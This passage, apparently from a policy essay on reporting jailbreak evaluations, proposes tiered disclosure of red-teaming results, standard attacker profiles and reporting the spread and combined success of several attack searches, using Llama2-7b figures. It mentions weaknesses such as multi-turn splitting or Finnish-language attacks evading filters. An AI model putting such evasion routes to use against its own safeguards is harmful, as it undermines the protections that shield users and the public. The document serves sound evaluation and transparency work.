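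Official guidance already allows for this. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers publish as much about their safeguards as they can without making them ineffective, and share the most sensitive details only with suitable authorities. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers show their full reasoning to outside reviewers and publish a redacted version.

Feffer and colleagues print the templates for their instructions, which were already public, but share the attacks and responses only on request, with researchers and the safety teams of the affected developers. They also cut off an example about ricin before the dangerous steps. When instructions are too risky to print, they recommend describing them along the 13 dimensions from their review. For example, a developer could say that its instructions were about 300 words long, named one type of harm, included two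 examples and set no ethical limits.

Applied to the disclosure list, a tiered system might look like this:

| Reader | What the developer shares |
|---|---|
| The public | The attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget; languages and turns; a description of the instructions and seed pool; success rates; the judge's error rates |
| Customers and researchers under an agreement | Full instructions, filter thresholds, penalty weights and samples of attacks that failed |
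| Regulators and government institutes | Successful attacks and complete records of the search |

However, a developer could use secrecy to hide a poor test, and the public would have to trust that the restricted material supports the published claim. An outside reviewer with access to all three tiers could check this, provided the developer doesn't control what the reviewer may say about it.

### Whether anyone would read it

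Few customers will read a 20-page threat model, and a journalist will probably quote one number from it. A developer should therefore describe the attacker in the same sentence as the number. For Llama2-7b, the developer could write that five kinds of single-message attack, limited to text that passes a loose filter, succeeded on 0% to 63% of 300 English requests. That sentence is much harder to misquote as a general claim about jailbreaks.

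Standard descriptions of attackers would also save space. An official who buys a Class 5 cabinet doesn't need to read how testers tried to open it, because the class specifies which kinds of entry the cabinet must resist and how long it must resist each. The U.S. AI Safety Institute encourages developers to share threat profiles with one another and the public. If several companies adopted the same profile, each could refer to it by name and describe only what it changed.

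Developers could train their models to resist the attackers in shared profiles and neglect other attackers. Image-recognition researchers had this problem with their limit on pixel changes. The profiles would need regular revision, and testers would need some freedom to try attackers that no profile describes.

### An incomplete list

No list of features to report can be complete. A test's result might depend on the time of day if a company changes its safeguards when traffic is heavy, and few testers would think to report that. New attacks will also make other features important, just as ciphers began to matter once models could decode them.

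This is a good reason to add to the list over time, but not to leave out features that researchers already know can change a result. Developers can also say when a claim would stop being valid. Similarly, the European Commission requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable would no longer hold. A jailbreak claim could expire when the developer changes the safeguards, when users gain a new kind of access, or when someone publishes an attack outside the tested set.

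A tester can also measure how much the unknown features might matter by running several searches with different priors and reporting the spread. If three very different searches succeed on 20%, 22% and 25% of requests, the choice between them hardly affects the conclusion. On Llama2-7b the rates ranged from 0% to 63%, so a conclusion based on a single search would depend heavily on which one the tester chose.

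The report should include the share of requests that at least one search broke, since an attacker can try more than one method. Readers can't calculate this share from the separate rates. For Llama2-7b, it could be as low as 63%, if the token search broke every request that the other attacks broke, or as high as 94%, if no two attacks broke the same request. Testers already have the results for each request, so they could calculate the share with almost no extra work.

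A narrow spread is reassuring only if the searches differ enough to find different weaknesses. All five attacks on Llama2-7b used a single message and started from English requests, so their results could agree and still miss a weakness in longer conversations. A sixth attack of the same kind would probably add less than splitting an existing attack across four messages, or running it in Finnish without the filter that rejects most Finnish requests.
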